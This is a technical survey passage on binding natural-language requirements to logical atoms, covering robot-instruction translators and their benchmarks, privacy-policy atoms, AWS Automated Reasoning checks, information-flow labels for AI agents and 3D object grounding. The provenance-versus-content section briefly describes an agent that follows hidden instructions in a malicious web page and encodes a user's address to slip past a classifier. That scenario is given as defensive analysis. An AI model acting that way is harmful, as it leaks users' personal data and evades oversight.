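Lang2LTL turns the phrase and each known name into a vector, a list of numbers that represents meaning, and picks the name whose vector is closest. "Long chair" is presumably closer to chair than to bench, so this method would pick the wrong name. A language model with the vocabulary in its prompt can do better, since it can infer that a long chair is a bench. However, it can also return a name that isn't in the vocabulary unless a programmer constrains its output.

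English and colleagues report F1 scores for this step, which combine the share of selected symbols that are right with the share of right symbols that the model selects. For arguments in the warehouse domain, GPT-4.1 mini reached 51.6%, Lang2LTL 61.8%, GPT-4o 70.3% and GinSign 94.2%. (Lang2LTL's score is for whole atoms, because it does not separate predicates from arguments.) But in search and rescue, GPT-4o scored 95.1% and GinSign 91.1%. The wording there is closer to the names, as when "the active gas leak" stands for active_gas_leak, and prompting seems to be enough. The comparison favours GinSign because it was trained on sentences from these domains, while the language models had only a prompt.

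The content of the prompt matters too. When English and colleagues first published the benchmark, they tried a prompt that described the warehouse's predicates and types but did not list its 80 items. With that prompt, GPT-4.1 mini grounded 34.4% of the atoms correctly. A model could interpret a sentence correctly and still write "long_chair", because the prompt did not include the item's declared name, "bench".

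### Vocabularies outside the training data

To find out how well GinSign transfers to a new domain, English and colleagues trained it on two domains and tested it on the third. The table gives accuracy, then F1, for the models they trained for only one step.

| Domain left out of training | Predicates | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 100 / 100 | 95.2 / 66.8 |
| Search and rescue | 97.2 / 55.4 | 96.4 / 72.9 |
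| Warehouse | 99.2 / 86.8 | 96.9 / 63.6 |

English and colleagues call the F1 scores "respectable", but they are far below the accuracies. One possible cause is computing F1 for each symbol and averaging the results with equal weight. Suppose 95 of 100 phrases refer to ten common items and the model gets them all right, while the other five phrases refer to five rare items and the model gets them all wrong. Accuracy is 95%, but the average F1 is only about two thirds. Another possible cause is that a model that labels every word gains accuracy from the many words that belong to no atom. In either case, accuracy is less informative than F1 for someone whose safety rule concerns a gas leak that the training data never mentioned.

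New functions in a familiar system also cause errors. When English and colleagues withheld certain predicates from training, including deliver, the jointly trained model chose the right predicate 85.1% of the time for the warehouse and 83.1% for the traffic lights.

### How errors add up over several atoms

A formula is wrong if any of its atoms is wrong. In the original VLTL-Bench tests, GPT-4o mini grounded 82.3% of the search-and-rescue atoms correctly, but it got the whole set of atoms right for only 68.6% of the sentences.

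If each of k atoms has probability ε of being bound wrongly, the probability that all k are bound correctly lies between 1 − kε and 1 − ε. It equals (1 − ε)^k if the errors are independent. With ε = 0.177 and two atoms, the bounds are 64.6% and 82.3%, and independence gives 67.7%, close to the measured figure. The comparison is rough because the sentences differ in their number of atoms.

Real specifications use many more atoms than these sentences. If each atom is bound correctly 97% of the time and errors are independent, a specification with ten distinct atoms has all its bindings right only 74% of the time, and one with 36 has them all right only 33% of the time. Even at 99% per atom, the figure for 36 atoms is 70%. These figures depend on the number of distinct phrases, because a translator with a fixed table of bindings makes the same mistake wherever a phrase recurs. Repeated phrases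 therefore add no separate errors, but one wrong binding can corrupt several rules.

### Results with 2026 models

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini are several generations old, so these figures are weak evidence of what a current model can do. Schön and colleagues, who published their translator in November 2026, also tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On 599 commands for a mine rover, Opus 5.5 produced a formula equivalent to the reference 97.2% of the time and Astra 96.2%. The prompt listed the rover's entire fixed vocabulary of 36 atoms: 20 places, eight actions, three sensor readings, a battery state and four atoms for blasting.

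The same models scored 91.0% and 88.5% on 678 commands for a robot with an open vocabulary, meaning that nobody lists the atoms in advance. A hand-written rule extracts them from the command, turning "street 5" into street_5. For 98.2% of the commands, the extracted list contains every atom that the correct formula needs, and the rest have typos or inconsistent names. Schön and colleagues prove that a translator's accuracy cannot exceed the probability that the intended formula is among those it can produce. A translator that chooses only from the extracted atoms therefore cannot score above 98.2% here.

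Neither test is as hard on binding as the long chair, since "street 5" practically contains the name of its atom. Binding is even easier in the benchmark from *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), whose atoms are five colours. Yet in tests by Schön and colleagues, Opus 5.5 reached only 74.0% and Astra 73.3% on its deeply nested formulas. VLTL-Bench has simple logic but awkward names, the reverse of the colour benchmark, so which step looks like the bottleneck depends heavily on how the test was designed.

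Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, measured binding for signal temporal logic (STL), whose atoms compare a measured quantity with a threshold. In STL, "within half an hour, be above 10,000 feet at 200 knots or more" becomes

F[0,1800](altitude > 3048.0 ∧ speed ≥ 102.89),

with times in seconds, heights in metres and speeds in metres per second. The translator has to pick the right signal and also convert the units. Ye and colleagues report a score for the formula's skeleton alone and another for the complete formula. On English sentences, GPT-5.4 scored 24% and 22%, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28% and 26%, and DeepSeek-V4 scored 33% and 31%. So when these models got the skeleton right, they also got the signals and numbers right more than nine times in ten, although those sentences were probably the easier ones.

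The low totals are partly an effect of strict matching. When people checked 100 English outputs by hand, they accepted 53% of those from Opus 4.7. Ye and colleagues had told them to accept formulas that differed from the reference only in a predicate's name. This makes sense for judging whether a model interpreted a sentence correctly, but a monitor whose signal is named altitude cannot evaluate a formula about flight_height until someone links the two names.

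### What the statistical guarantees cover

Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to bound the error rate instead of only measuring it. In *ConformalNL2LTL*, a language model builds the formula one symbol at a time, each an operator or an atom. The user declares the robot's skills but no list of atoms, so the model creates the atoms from the instruction.

In the paper's example, the instruction is "Pick up the red box and place it in storage". To choose the formula's first atom, the system queries the model five times. The model returns p_red_box twice, and p_red_package, p_green_bottle and a malformed string once each. The system discards the malformed string, which leaves frequencies of 0.5 for p_red_box and 0.25 for each of the other two names. It then merges names whose meanings are similar enough, so p_red_package counts as p_red_box, and the frequencies become 0.75 for p_red_box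 and 0.25 for p_green_bottle.

The system sets the minimum acceptable frequency by conformal prediction, a method that uses solved examples to turn any confidence score into a guarantee. For each of D instructions with known formulas, the researchers record the lowest frequency that the correct symbol received at any step, from either the main model or a second one, and subtract it from 1. Let q be the ⌈(D+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of these D scores, where α is the error rate the user will tolerate. For a new instruction, the system keeps every candidate with a frequency of at least 1 − q. If q is 0.3, only p_red_box remains and the system adds it to the formula. If q is 0.8, p_green_bottle remains too, so the system consults the second model, and then a person if both models leave more than one candidate.

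The finished formula is guaranteed to be equivalent to the instruction with probability at least 1 − α. Because each score uses the worst step, the bound applies to the whole formula, and errors do not build up from atom to atom as they did in the previous calculation. In experiments, the method reached 99% with a user intervention rate of 0.378%.

This guarantee covers the choice of atoms, but only on average over instructions from the same source as the solved examples, so it doesn't apply to any single instruction or to a new kind of user. It also assumes that the person answers correctly when asked. The instruction's surroundings are not an input, so a formula about p_red_box can count as correct even when the room has two red boxes or none. In the merging step, a threshold that merges "car" and "vehicle" may also merge "chair" and "bench", which must be kept separate in the warehouse.

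*SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the translator unchanged and adds a filter that either accepts its formula or withholds it. The filter's score has two parts. For the first, a language model translates the formula back into English and another model compares the result with the original sentence. For the second, the system translates the sentence several times and checks how often the formulas agree. Solved examples again set the cut-off.

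The filter's bound is on the probability that a formula is both accepted and wrong, counted over all sentences, including those whose formulas the filter withholds. The error rate among accepted formulas can therefore be higher than the bound. With GPT-5.2 translating into STL and a bound of 10%, the filter accepted 34.7% of the formulas, so up to 29% of the accepted ones could be wrong without breaking the bound (0.10 / 0.347 ≈ 0.29). On the LTL sentences, where GPT-5.2 made errors at least half the time, the filter could not certify a 10% bound and withheld everything.

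The method could catch wrong atoms, but the experiments barely test this. The STL and LTL sentences contain placeholders such as prop_1, and the back-translation prompt requires the model to copy them unchanged, so the certified error rate on those tests covers only errors in logic. A third set of tests, on the spatial logic SpaTiaL, uses named objects, but the instructions already contain the system's own identifiers. One, for example, is to keep obj_r inside reg_sort.

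### Phrases with no counterpart

The function g_S is total, so it assigns an atom to every placeholder. Suppose a warehouse manager writes "never pick up the ladder", but none of the 80 items is a ladder. GinSign's tournament still picks a winner from each group of 20 and then an overall winner, so the rule might become G ¬pickup(bench). The formula and its atom are both valid, but they don't stop the robot from picking up the ladder.

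The training procedure makes this outcome likely because every list contains the right answer, so the model is never trained to reject a list. VLTL-Bench could not reveal the problem. Its generator starts from an atom and writes a phrase for it, so each phrase has exactly one matching atom.

An obvious fix is to let the model output ⊥ ("no match") and report this to whoever wrote the requirement. The model would need examples of phrases that match nothing in the system's vocabulary to learn when to output ⊥, and someone would have to decide how many unnecessary questions users will tolerate.

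An open vocabulary has the opposite problem, because the translator can make up atoms that the system cannot evaluate. It will readily write G ¬p_ladder, which renders the sentence faithfully, even if no sensor or database field supplies a value for p_ladder. If the monitoring program treats a missing atom as false, the rule always counts as satisfied.

Some phrases, such as "a person" in a signature that lists individuals, match something other than a single atom. English and colleagues leave these cases for future work, along with numbers and time limits. They also acknowledge that their sentences come from a limited set of templates. The 100% scores for logic show that a model can learn 43 patterns, but those scores may not carry over to requirements that engineers wrote for each other.

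### What a correct match leaves open

A system could score perfectly on VLTL-Bench without defining when deliver(bench, loading_dock) is true. The proposition could become true when the robot receives the order, when its gripper opens at the dock, or when a clerk scans the bench.

Some of the benchmark's constants would be difficult to bind. The search-and-rescue signature includes nearest_flood, inactive_gas_leak and safe_victim as if they were names of fixed things. But the nearest flood changes as the robot moves, and an inactive gas leak can start again. The constant in avoid(nearest_flood) therefore refers to different floods at different steps.

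Good descriptions of the symbols help, and *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) includes them in the translator's input. In its automotive example, p stands for "lane departure detected", q for "obstacle detection active" and r for "driver override requested". Without these descriptions, no translator could tell whether a sentence saying that a sensor must calibrate after detecting an obstacle should become G(q → F s) or G(p → F r).

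In this example, "obstacle detection active" could mean that the car has detected an obstacle, or only that its detector is switched on. If q tracks the switch, G(q → F s) requires the car to eventually calibrate whenever the detector is on, even if the road is clear. The mine rover's low_battery is defined more clearly, as true while the charge is below 30%. But if an operator writes "come back when the battery is nearly empty" and means 10%, the phrase will be matched to the right symbol and the rover will still turn round earlier than intended.

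## Binding "user data" and other terms in software policies

An operator and a programmer can settle what low_battery means by agreeing on a percentage, but many terms in software policies don't reduce to one number. Take a web shop whose managers tell the engineers: "never send user data to a third party". With one step of the trace for each outgoing message, the rule becomes

G ¬(to_third_party ∧ user_data).

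Everything these atoms refer to is already inside a computer, so no camera can miss anything. The engineers still have at least three reasonable ways to bind user_data:

- **Fields.** The atom is true if the message contains a value from a listed database column, here the name, email, address and username columns of the customer table.
- **Provenance.** The atom is true if any part of the message derives from something a user typed or uploaded, however many computations lie in between.
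- **Content.** A trained classifier reads the message, and the atom is true if its score for "contains personal information" passes a threshold.

The table runs four messages through all three. The content column is a guess at what a typical classifier would do.

| Message contains | Fields | Provenance | Content | Personal data under EU law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a home address that a user pasted into a support ticket | false | true | true | yes |
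| a hash of a user's email address | false | true | false | usually |
| "the average order in March was €38" | false | true | false | no |
| the public username night_heron_84 | true | true | false | yes |

The field binding misses the address because nobody listed the column that holds ticket texts. A hash function turns the email address into a string that looks random, so the classifier does not flag it as personal. But an advertising firm that already has the address can hash its own copy and match the two hashes. The provenance binding blocks the average because it is computed from orders that users typed in, although the average reveals nothing about any one customer.

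The last column follows Article 4(1) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The definition lists online identifiers and makes no exception for public information, so the username counts. Whether the hash counts depends on whether someone could realistically link it to a person. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that data of this kind are not always personal data for everyone. The right truth value can therefore depend on who receives the message, which none of the three bindings takes into account.

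The legal definition may also differ from what the managers meant. An engineering drawing that a business customer uploads is not personal data, but the customer would not want a competitor to have it. A credit score that the shop buys from an agency is personal data, but it derives from nothing the user typed, so even the provenance binding misses it. The atom to_third_party has a similar problem. Under Article 4(10), a firm that processes data on the company's behalf, such as a cloud host, is not a third party. If an engineer binds to_third_party to "any address outside our own domain", the nightly backup to the cloud host violates the policy.

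### Picking a signal from a menu

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) makes the binding a separate step. Users write requirements in a restricted English with fixed fields, and FRET translates them into temporal logic. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) applies the tool to a robot that helps people dress.

In *Bridging the Gap Between Requirements and Model Analysis*, Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues connect the names in FRET requirements to models in Simulink, a program in which engineers model control systems as block diagrams. The software extracts the model's components and ports, and the user picks the right port for each name from a drop-down menu. The software links names automatically if they already match, but they rarely do, because different engineers write the requirements and the models.

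*The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges* (Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues) follows one requirement for an aircraft autopilot through the whole process. If the aircraft is banked by more than 30 degrees when the pilot engages "roll hold", the autopilot must set its hold angle to 30 degrees in the same direction. A requirements expert and a control engineer mapped `roll_angle` to the port `Phi`, `roll_hold_reference` to `PhiRef_cmd` and `roll_hold` to `RollHold`.

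The model checker refuted the requirement. In its counterexample, the roll angle at engagement is −90 degrees, but the reference is 0, the roll angle one step earlier. The team then wrote a version in which the reference must equal the previous step's roll angle, and the checker proved it. Mavridou and colleagues believe that the model is at fault, since the requirement concerns the angle at the time of engagement. The proved version also no longer limits the reference to 30 degrees, so a reader who saw only the word "valid" would misunderstand what the autopilot does. Both versions use the same ports, so choosing a port from the menu determines which signal an atom refers to, but not the time step at which that signal is read.

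A wrong choice from the menu would be easy to overlook. Phi and PhiRef_cmd are both angles, so comparing data types would not reveal a swap. The study did not directly measure how often this happens. Of the 74 requirements, the team formalised 69 and ran the checker on 64, of which 23 were proved, 23 refuted and 18 undecided. A refutation can come from a faulty model, a misread sentence or a wrong port, and these totals do not separate the three.

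### A dictionary for satellite signals

Picking ports by hand takes time when a system has a thousand requirements. *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a data dictionary for the software that controls the orientation of satellites in low Earth orbit. A program collects variable names, types and explanations from the interface tables in the requirement documents, and aerospace engineers review the links between terms and variables. For example, "sun" and "sunlight" both map to flagSP, so "if the sun is detected" becomes flagSP = TRUE. The engineers pay particular attention to variables with similar names but different meanings, such as flagSP and flagSPS.

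Ma and colleagues built the dictionary from eight earlier projects and tested it on a ninth, a program that lets a satellite search for the Sun when its orientation is unknown. They added that project's own interface tables, which take priority when a term has meant different variables in different projects. Experts could express 76 of the document's 79 requirements in LTL. Using GPT-4o, the system got 67 of them right, and 85% of the formulas it produced were correct. Without the dictionary it got 53 right, and precision fell to 69%. Most of the additional errors were wrong bindings, including confusions of flagSP with flagSPS. A current model would presumably handle the jargon better, but it could not work out what flagSPS means on a particular satellite from general knowledge alone.

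One entry shows how an error can remain after a review. The requirement's condition is that the rotation rates on all axes stay below 0.15° per second for 44.8 seconds. In their text Ma and colleagues bind it to dwCount > 44.8s, but in an illustration they write dwCount <= 44.8s. The two atoms have opposite truth values at every step. Under the illustration's version, the satellite would count as stable only until it had been stable for long enough. This is probably a slip, but a reviewer skimming the formulas could easily miss it.

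Both versions also omit the 0.15 threshold. It must be in whatever code advances dwCount, and a programmer could change it to 1.5 without changing any formula.

Carmakers have to choose from a longer list of names. In *Req2Road*, Zyberaj, Mazur and colleagues (2026) used language models to choose the signals for a system that detects a child left in a parked car. From a shortlist of 16 signals, GPT-4o-mini picked the four correct ones and no others. From the full catalogue of 982, it picked two of the four correct signals and four wrong ones. One task with four signals is too little to estimate an error rate, but the drop in accuracy explains why Zyberaj and colleagues filter the catalogue first. The filter is then part of the binding, because the model cannot choose a signal that the filter has removed.

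### Variable descriptions in Automated Reasoning checks

Automated Reasoning checks, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), tests a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy. The company uploads a document, such as a staff handbook, and a language model drafts logical rules from it, along with variables that each have a name, a type and an English description. When the chatbot answers a question, several language models translate the exchange into values for those variables, and a solver determines whether the answer follows from the rules. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the solver's step is mathematically sound, but the translation may contain errors.

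The description serves as the binding here because the translating models use it to match phrases to variables. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* gives the example of tenureMonths with the description "How long the employee has worked," which may lead a model to translate "2 years" as tenureMonths = 2 instead of 24. If the rule grants parental leave to full-time staff with more than 12 months of service, the solver then cannot confirm that a full-time employee with 2 years of service qualifies. The opposite error is more harmful, because translating "15 weeks" as tenureMonths = 15 would let the solver prove that a recent hire is entitled to leave.

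The web shop could define a variable containsUserData in the same way. A description such as "whether the message contains personal information" would leave the models to judge whether the hash, the average and the username count. A useful description would have to specify whether each of them does.

A VALID verdict covers only what the variables capture. In AWS's example, a student says that homework may be late because of a fake doctor's note, and the answer may be judged VALID if no variable records whether a note is fake. The service will probably list the phrase as untranslated, a "no match" result that GinSign lacks. The variables' values also come from the conversation, so an employee who falsely mentions 18 months of service gets the answer for 18 months, whatever the payroll database contains.

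Experts can correct the drafted variables, but this step is optional. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, the paper behind the service, An, Bayless and colleagues first tested it without expert review. Their headline figure is 99.4% "soundness", meaning that 10 of 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals. The service approved only 179 answers, so 5.6% of its approvals were wrong. It approved 14.9% of the answers that deserved approval. These figures cover the whole pipeline, so they don't give a separate error rate for bindings.

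A smaller test on Ryanair's refund policy comes closer to one. Before human review, the service approved 11 of the 44 correct answers and two wrong ones. After several person-hours of work on the rules and variables, it approved 20 of the 44 and no wrong ones. Only about a third of the tests were kept out of the review, so the improvement may be somewhat overstated. An and colleagues found that variables typically needed adding or revising when the service could not translate an answer or when its models disagreed about the translation.

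Overlapping variables, such as tenureMonths and monthsOfService, cause such disagreements, and the service reports them, but it gives no similar warning when all the models misread a vague description in the same way. Reading every description would catch more of these errors, but that can mean a lot of reading, since one 274-page document produced 1,968 variables. AWS now links each rule and variable to passages in the original document, as it announced in *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026). These links help a reviewer compare a variable with the handbook, but not with what employees will type.

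### Labels that travel with the data

Language models increasingly work as agents that read databases, call other programs and send messages. Information-flow control makes the provenance binding for such systems by attaching a label to each piece of data and passing it on to whatever a program computes from that data. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), a value z derived from x and y gets the label

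ℓ_z = ℓ_x ⊔ ℓ_y,

where ⊔ gives the least restrictive label that respects both. An agent may send data out only if every recipient may read it.

Suppose a label is the set of people who may read something. Anna's support ticket has the label {Anna, shop staff}, and the shop's help page has a label that includes everyone. A reply that draws on both may go only to people in both sets, which leaves Anna and the staff. If the agent tries to send the reply to a courier company, the system blocks the call.

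The people who deploy the agent write the labels, with help from the programmers of its tools. In *SPA* (2026), each deployment defines its own levels of confidentiality and, separately, of trustworthiness. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes how labels then enter with the data that tools read. By default, its design treats the user's messages as trusted and public. If Anna types her address into the chat instead of a ticket, the default label lets the agent send it to anyone. To prevent this, the web shop would have to choose another label, which the design allows.

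A label also belongs to one copy of a value. The username night_heron_84 may carry a restrictive label when the agent reads it from the customer table, but probably won't when the agent reads it from a public forum.

Published error rates for labels are scarce. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* assumes that the tools' code is trustworthy, so its guarantee does not cover a tool that attaches the wrong label.

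Language models cause a further problem because nobody can yet trace which parts of a model's output depend on which inputs. For now, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a system can only give the output the labels of all the inputs. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) keeps one label that summarises everything a computation has read so far. Once the agent has read Anna's ticket, a message to the courier that contains only the shop's opening hours has the ticket's label too. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls this "label explosion", where every piece of data eventually has every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

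### Provenance or content

Covering too much has an advantage for a rule that only forbids things. Let U stand for user data as the managers mean it, and P for the provenance atom. If U → P holds for every message, then

G ¬(to_third_party ∧ P) implies G ¬(to_third_party ∧ U),

so a proof about labels also establishes the rule that the managers wanted. The price is the useful messages that the system blocks, like the average order. The premise U → P can fail, as it does for the credit score, but engineers can look for failures one data source at a time. They can also check P itself against a log of where each value came from, without having to agree on what counts as personal.

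The content classifier comes closer to what the managers meant in the case of the average, and it also recognises an address that reached the system by an unexpected route. Its errors are harder to bound, because people have to read messages and judge whether someone is identifiable, and they will sometimes disagree. The classifier is also easier to evade. An agent that follows hidden instructions in a malicious web page could encode Anna's address as a string of digits, which the classifier might pass, whereas the label would stay attached to the encoded address.

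Engineers can combine the two through declassification, a controlled exception that lets selected labelled data out. For the average, a programmer could write one database function that refuses any group of fewer than, say, 50 customers and labels its result public. That function is a new binding for "aggregate", but a colleague can review it in an afternoon. Free text is harder to declassify. If a classifier decides which replies may lose their label, its errors affect only those replies, though these may be most of what a support agent writes.

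*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing hard labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each input. A policy using these estimates could release the opening hours but withhold the address. The estimates would have errors, so engineers would have to test them as they would test a classifier.

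## Finding the object or place a phrase refers to

Unlike a database column, the red book on the table has no name that a program can look up. Someone who asks a robot to fetch it has to use a referring expression, a phrase that picks out a particular thing by naming or describing it. Before the robot can evaluate an atom such as "the robot is holding the red book on the table", it has to find the phrase's referent, the object the speaker means. If it identifies a different red book as the referent, it will fetch the wrong one.

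### Landmarks from a map database

*Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduces Lang2LTL, the translator that often chose the wrong item in the warehouse benchmark. Lang2LTL was designed for navigation and relies on a database of landmarks. Each landmark has an identifier k and a pair (z, f), where z is a description, such as a name, street and type of shop, and f: S → {0, 1} is a function that returns the atom's truth value for each state of the robot. Here, f tests whether the robot is close to the landmark. The database already links each symbol to the world, so Lang2LTL only has to find the right entry.

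Take the command to go to the store on Main Street, but only after visiting the bank.

1. GPT-4 copies out the referring expressions, "the store on Main Street" and "the bank".
2. For each expression, the system picks the entry whose description z has the closest vector, here walmart and chase.
3. The system lifts the sentence, with A and B as placeholders, and a small language model translates the result into F A ∧ (¬A U B). The system then puts walmart and chase back in.

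Liu and colleagues tested the system on 2,100 commands for 21 cities, with landmarks from OpenStreetMap. It recognised 98.0% of the expressions and matched 98.2% to the right landmark, but only 81.8% of the complete formulas were correct, so most of the errors came from the logic. In the warehouse, most of the errors came from recognising or matching the expressions.

The city phrases were easier to match because GPT-4 had written them by paraphrasing the database entries. For example, it wrote "Chinese cafe on South King Street" from the entry for Fortuna Cafe, which lists a cuisine and an address. On commands that crowd workers had written for an earlier map system, accuracy fell to 49.4%, with both wrong landmarks and wrong logic counted as errors.

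### Descriptions in place of a database

*Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models* (Quartey, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) introduced LIMP, a system that does not need a database of furniture, which few homes have. Quartey also describes the system in the dissertation. The robot first tours the building with a camera that also measures depth, and builds a 3D map that records shapes but no names. Each instruction then determines which things on the map get a name.

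In the main example, a user tells the robot "Bring the green plush toy to the whiteboard in front of it" and warns it about another robot in front of the toy. GPT-4 first writes an ordinary LTL formula whose atoms are the names of objects:

F(green_plush_toy ∧ F(whiteboard ∧ ¬robot)).

A noun can serve as an atom when the only question is where the robot is. As Hsiung and colleagues point out, it can't when the robot handles things, because an atom such as "the ball is in the small bucket" depends on two objects and their attributes. In a second stage, GPT-4 therefore rewrites the formula with three predicates, near, pick and release:

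F(A ∧ F(B ∧ F(C ∧ ¬D ∧ F E))), where

- A is near[green_plush_toy]
- B is pick[green_plush_toy]
- C is near[whiteboard::isinfrontof(green_plush_toy)]
- D is near[robot::isinfrontof(green_plush_toy)]
- E is release[green_plush_toy, whiteboard::isinfrontof(green_plush_toy)].

Quartey calls the text in square brackets a composable referent descriptor. The double colon can be read as "that", and descriptors can contain other descriptors. "The yellow cabinet above the fridge that is next to the stove" becomes yellow_cabinet::isabove(fridge::isnextto(stove)).

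In LTL, ¬D applies only at the step where the robot reaches the whiteboard, but the user presumably meant the warning to cover the whole trip. The planner enforces more than the formula requires, because it treats the area around anything under a negation as an obstacle when it looks for a path.

To bind a descriptor to a region of the map, LIMP goes through the following steps.

1. **Detection.** OWL-ViT, a detector that accepts any phrase as its search term, marks every whiteboard, green plush toy and robot in the pictures from the tour. A second model, SAM, outlines the pixels that belong to each.
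2. **Position.** The depth reading at the centre of each outline gives the object a single point on the 3D map.
3. **Filtering.** If W is the set of whiteboards and G the set of toys, the program keeps S = {w ∈ W : isinfrontof(w, g) for some g ∈ G}.
4. **Region.** Every point within a distance θ of an object in S counts as near it. Someone sets θ in advance, or a language model guesses it from the instruction.

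### "On" and "left of"

LIMP has eight spatial comparators: between, above, below, left of, right of, next to, in front of and behind. Each compares coordinates with a fixed threshold. For instance, isabove(a, b) is true if a is higher than b by at least the threshold, however far apart the two are horizontally.

None of the eight means "on". For "the red book on the table", the translator would probably fall back on isabove. Suppose the table's centre is at a height of 0.74 m, the book on it is at 0.77 m, and another red book is on a shelf across the room at 1.60 m. With a threshold of 10 cm, the book on the shelf passes and the one on the table fails. With 2 cm, both pass. No threshold picks out only the book on the table, because any threshold that book passes, the higher one passes too. Adding isnextto would exclude the book on the shelf, if the translator thought to add it.

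"Left of" depends on a viewpoint. LIMP always uses the map's origin, and Quartey justifies this by noting that English speakers usually describe positions relative to a viewpoint. That viewpoint is normally the speaker's own, though. If the speaker faces the map's origin from the other side of the sofa, a lamp they describe as "to the left of the sofa" is to its right when viewed from the origin.

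*GuideGround* (2026) reports higher accuracy with several viewpoints than with one. Its system makes a separate guess for each viewpoint, and if the guesses disagree without a clear favourite, a vision-language model chooses between them. On a benchmark of descriptions of objects in scanned rooms, the system found the right object 60.1% of the time with one viewpoint, 68.1% with four, and 65.5% with eight.

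### What LIMP's tests measured

Quartey and colleagues tested LIMP on 150 instructions in five real environments. They compared it with NLMap-SayCan, where a language model lists the steps of a plan, and Code-as-Policies, where it writes a program. Both baselines used the same version of GPT-4, descriptors, spatial comparators and path planner as LIMP, so the comparison mostly tests the value of using an LTL formula. The table gives the percentage of instructions for which each system produced a plan that met all the spatial and temporal conditions.

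| Type of instruction | Number | LIMP | NLMap-SayCan | Code-as-Policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed descriptions of objects | 24 | 79 | 75 | 46 |
| Complex language | 25 | 76 | 96 | 68 |
| Simple "move this to that" | 25 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Complex order of events | 37 | 65 | 35 | 38 |
| Spatial descriptions and order of events | 39 | 79 | 38 | 38 |

LIMP did worse than NLMap-SayCan on complex language, such as a request from someone who likes fruit to put "something I would like" on the yellow sofa. That phrase doesn't describe a particular object, and Quartey says LIMP's translation step was not designed to infer one.

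Quartey and colleagues also scored the descriptors by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the length of the correct text. LIMP scored 0.07 for referents, 0.04 for things to avoid and 0.03 for spatial relations. NLMap-SayCan scored 0.09, 0.12 and 0.05, and Code-as-Policies scored 0.22, 0.24 and 0.06. These scores compare only text, so a descriptor can match the correct text word for word and still select the wrong whiteboard on the map.

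The user's check has the same gap. Before planning, LIMP lists the descriptors it has extracted and asks whether they match the user's intention. It then describes each subgoal in English, such as being near the toy without having picked it up. If the user objects, GPT-4 tries again with the correction. This catches a misread sentence but not a misidentified object, because the user approves only a description, such as "the whiteboard in front of the green plush toy", and the program may still mark the wrong whiteboard. The user can check which one it marked in a 3D view of the map, but can't correct a misidentified object through the dialogue, even though Quartey names such misidentifications as the main source of error in spatial grounding.

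### How often systems find the right object

LIMP's detectors date from 2022 and 2023, and newer systems have attempted the same task on larger benchmarks. Nr3D has about 41,500 descriptions that people wrote of objects in scanned rooms, where each room has at least one other object of the same kind. GuideGround scored its 68.1% on this test, and the best earlier method it lists reached 65.2%. GuideGround was right 74.6% of the time when the room had one other object of the same kind, and 61.8% when it had several. Its task was also easier than a robot's, because the benchmark supplies the outlines of all objects and the system only has to choose one. *Think, Act, Build* (2026) reached 68.0% without a finished 3D scan or any training on the task.

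General-purpose models are weaker on their own. GPT-5.6 Luna, which settles disagreements for GuideGround, scored 54.6% when it chose the object itself from text descriptions and rendered pictures, and 28.6% from text alone. Larger models may do better.

On ScanRefer, another benchmark, the system must also work out where the object is. An answer counts as correct if the predicted box and the true box share at least a quarter of the volume they cover together. *Qwen-3D* (2026) reports 62.8% for its larger model and 63.5% for UniVLG, a specialist system. But on rooms scanned with a different device, UniVLG got 32.3% and a smaller version of Qwen-3D got 55.7%. These figures are a better guide to performance in an ordinary flat, which won't have been in the training data. A robot that builds its map while moving has a harder task still. *Think While You Map* (2026) reports 52.9% on ScanRefer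 for such a system.

Much of the difficulty is in telling similar objects apart. According to *PruneGround* (2026), ScanRefer separates cases where the target is the only object of its class in the scene from cases where there are several. *Multiple Consistent 2D-3D Mappings for Robust Zero-Shot 3D Visual Grounding* (2026) reports that a system from 2024 scores 86.9% on the first group and 52.0% on the second. Where a scene has one fridge and several chairs, a rule about "the fridge" is therefore much more likely to be matched to the right object than a rule about "the chair by the window".

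In all these tests, each description has one correct target, so the tests can't show whether a system would notice that a description fits two objects or none.

### "The", "a" and "every"

A person who says "the whiteboard in front of the toy" assumes that there is exactly one such whiteboard. LIMP's filter does not check this, so the set S may have no members, one or several. If two whiteboards pass, the planner marks the surroundings of both as goals, and the robot may go to either. Lang2LTL chooses a single landmark, but if a city has two branches of Starbucks with the same description, it picks one at random. Liu and colleagues recommend that the robot ask the user instead.

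Sometimes the rest of the sentence shows which object a phrase refers to. *Robot-Initiated Specification Repair through Grounded Language Interaction* (Boteanu, Arkin and colleagues, 2017) describes a system in which the words "on the right" determine which of several cubes "the box" refers to. If the rest of the sentence doesn't help, a program could count the members of S, go ahead if there is one, and ask if there are more. But if the detector misses the second whiteboard, the program counts one candidate and goes ahead without asking.

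"A" and "every" need different formulas. With two televisions, t1 and t2:

- "Visit a television" is F(near(t1) ∨ near(t2)).
- "Visit every television" is F near(t1) ∧ F near(t2).
- "Never go near a television" is G ¬(near(t1) ∨ near(t2)).

In the last formula, "a" covers both televisions because the robot must never be near either. A single atom near[television], true whenever the robot is near any television, works for "visit a television" and "never go near a television", but not for "visit every television", since a robot that visits t1 and ignores t2 makes F near[television] true. So "every" requires one atom per object, and someone has to list the objects first.

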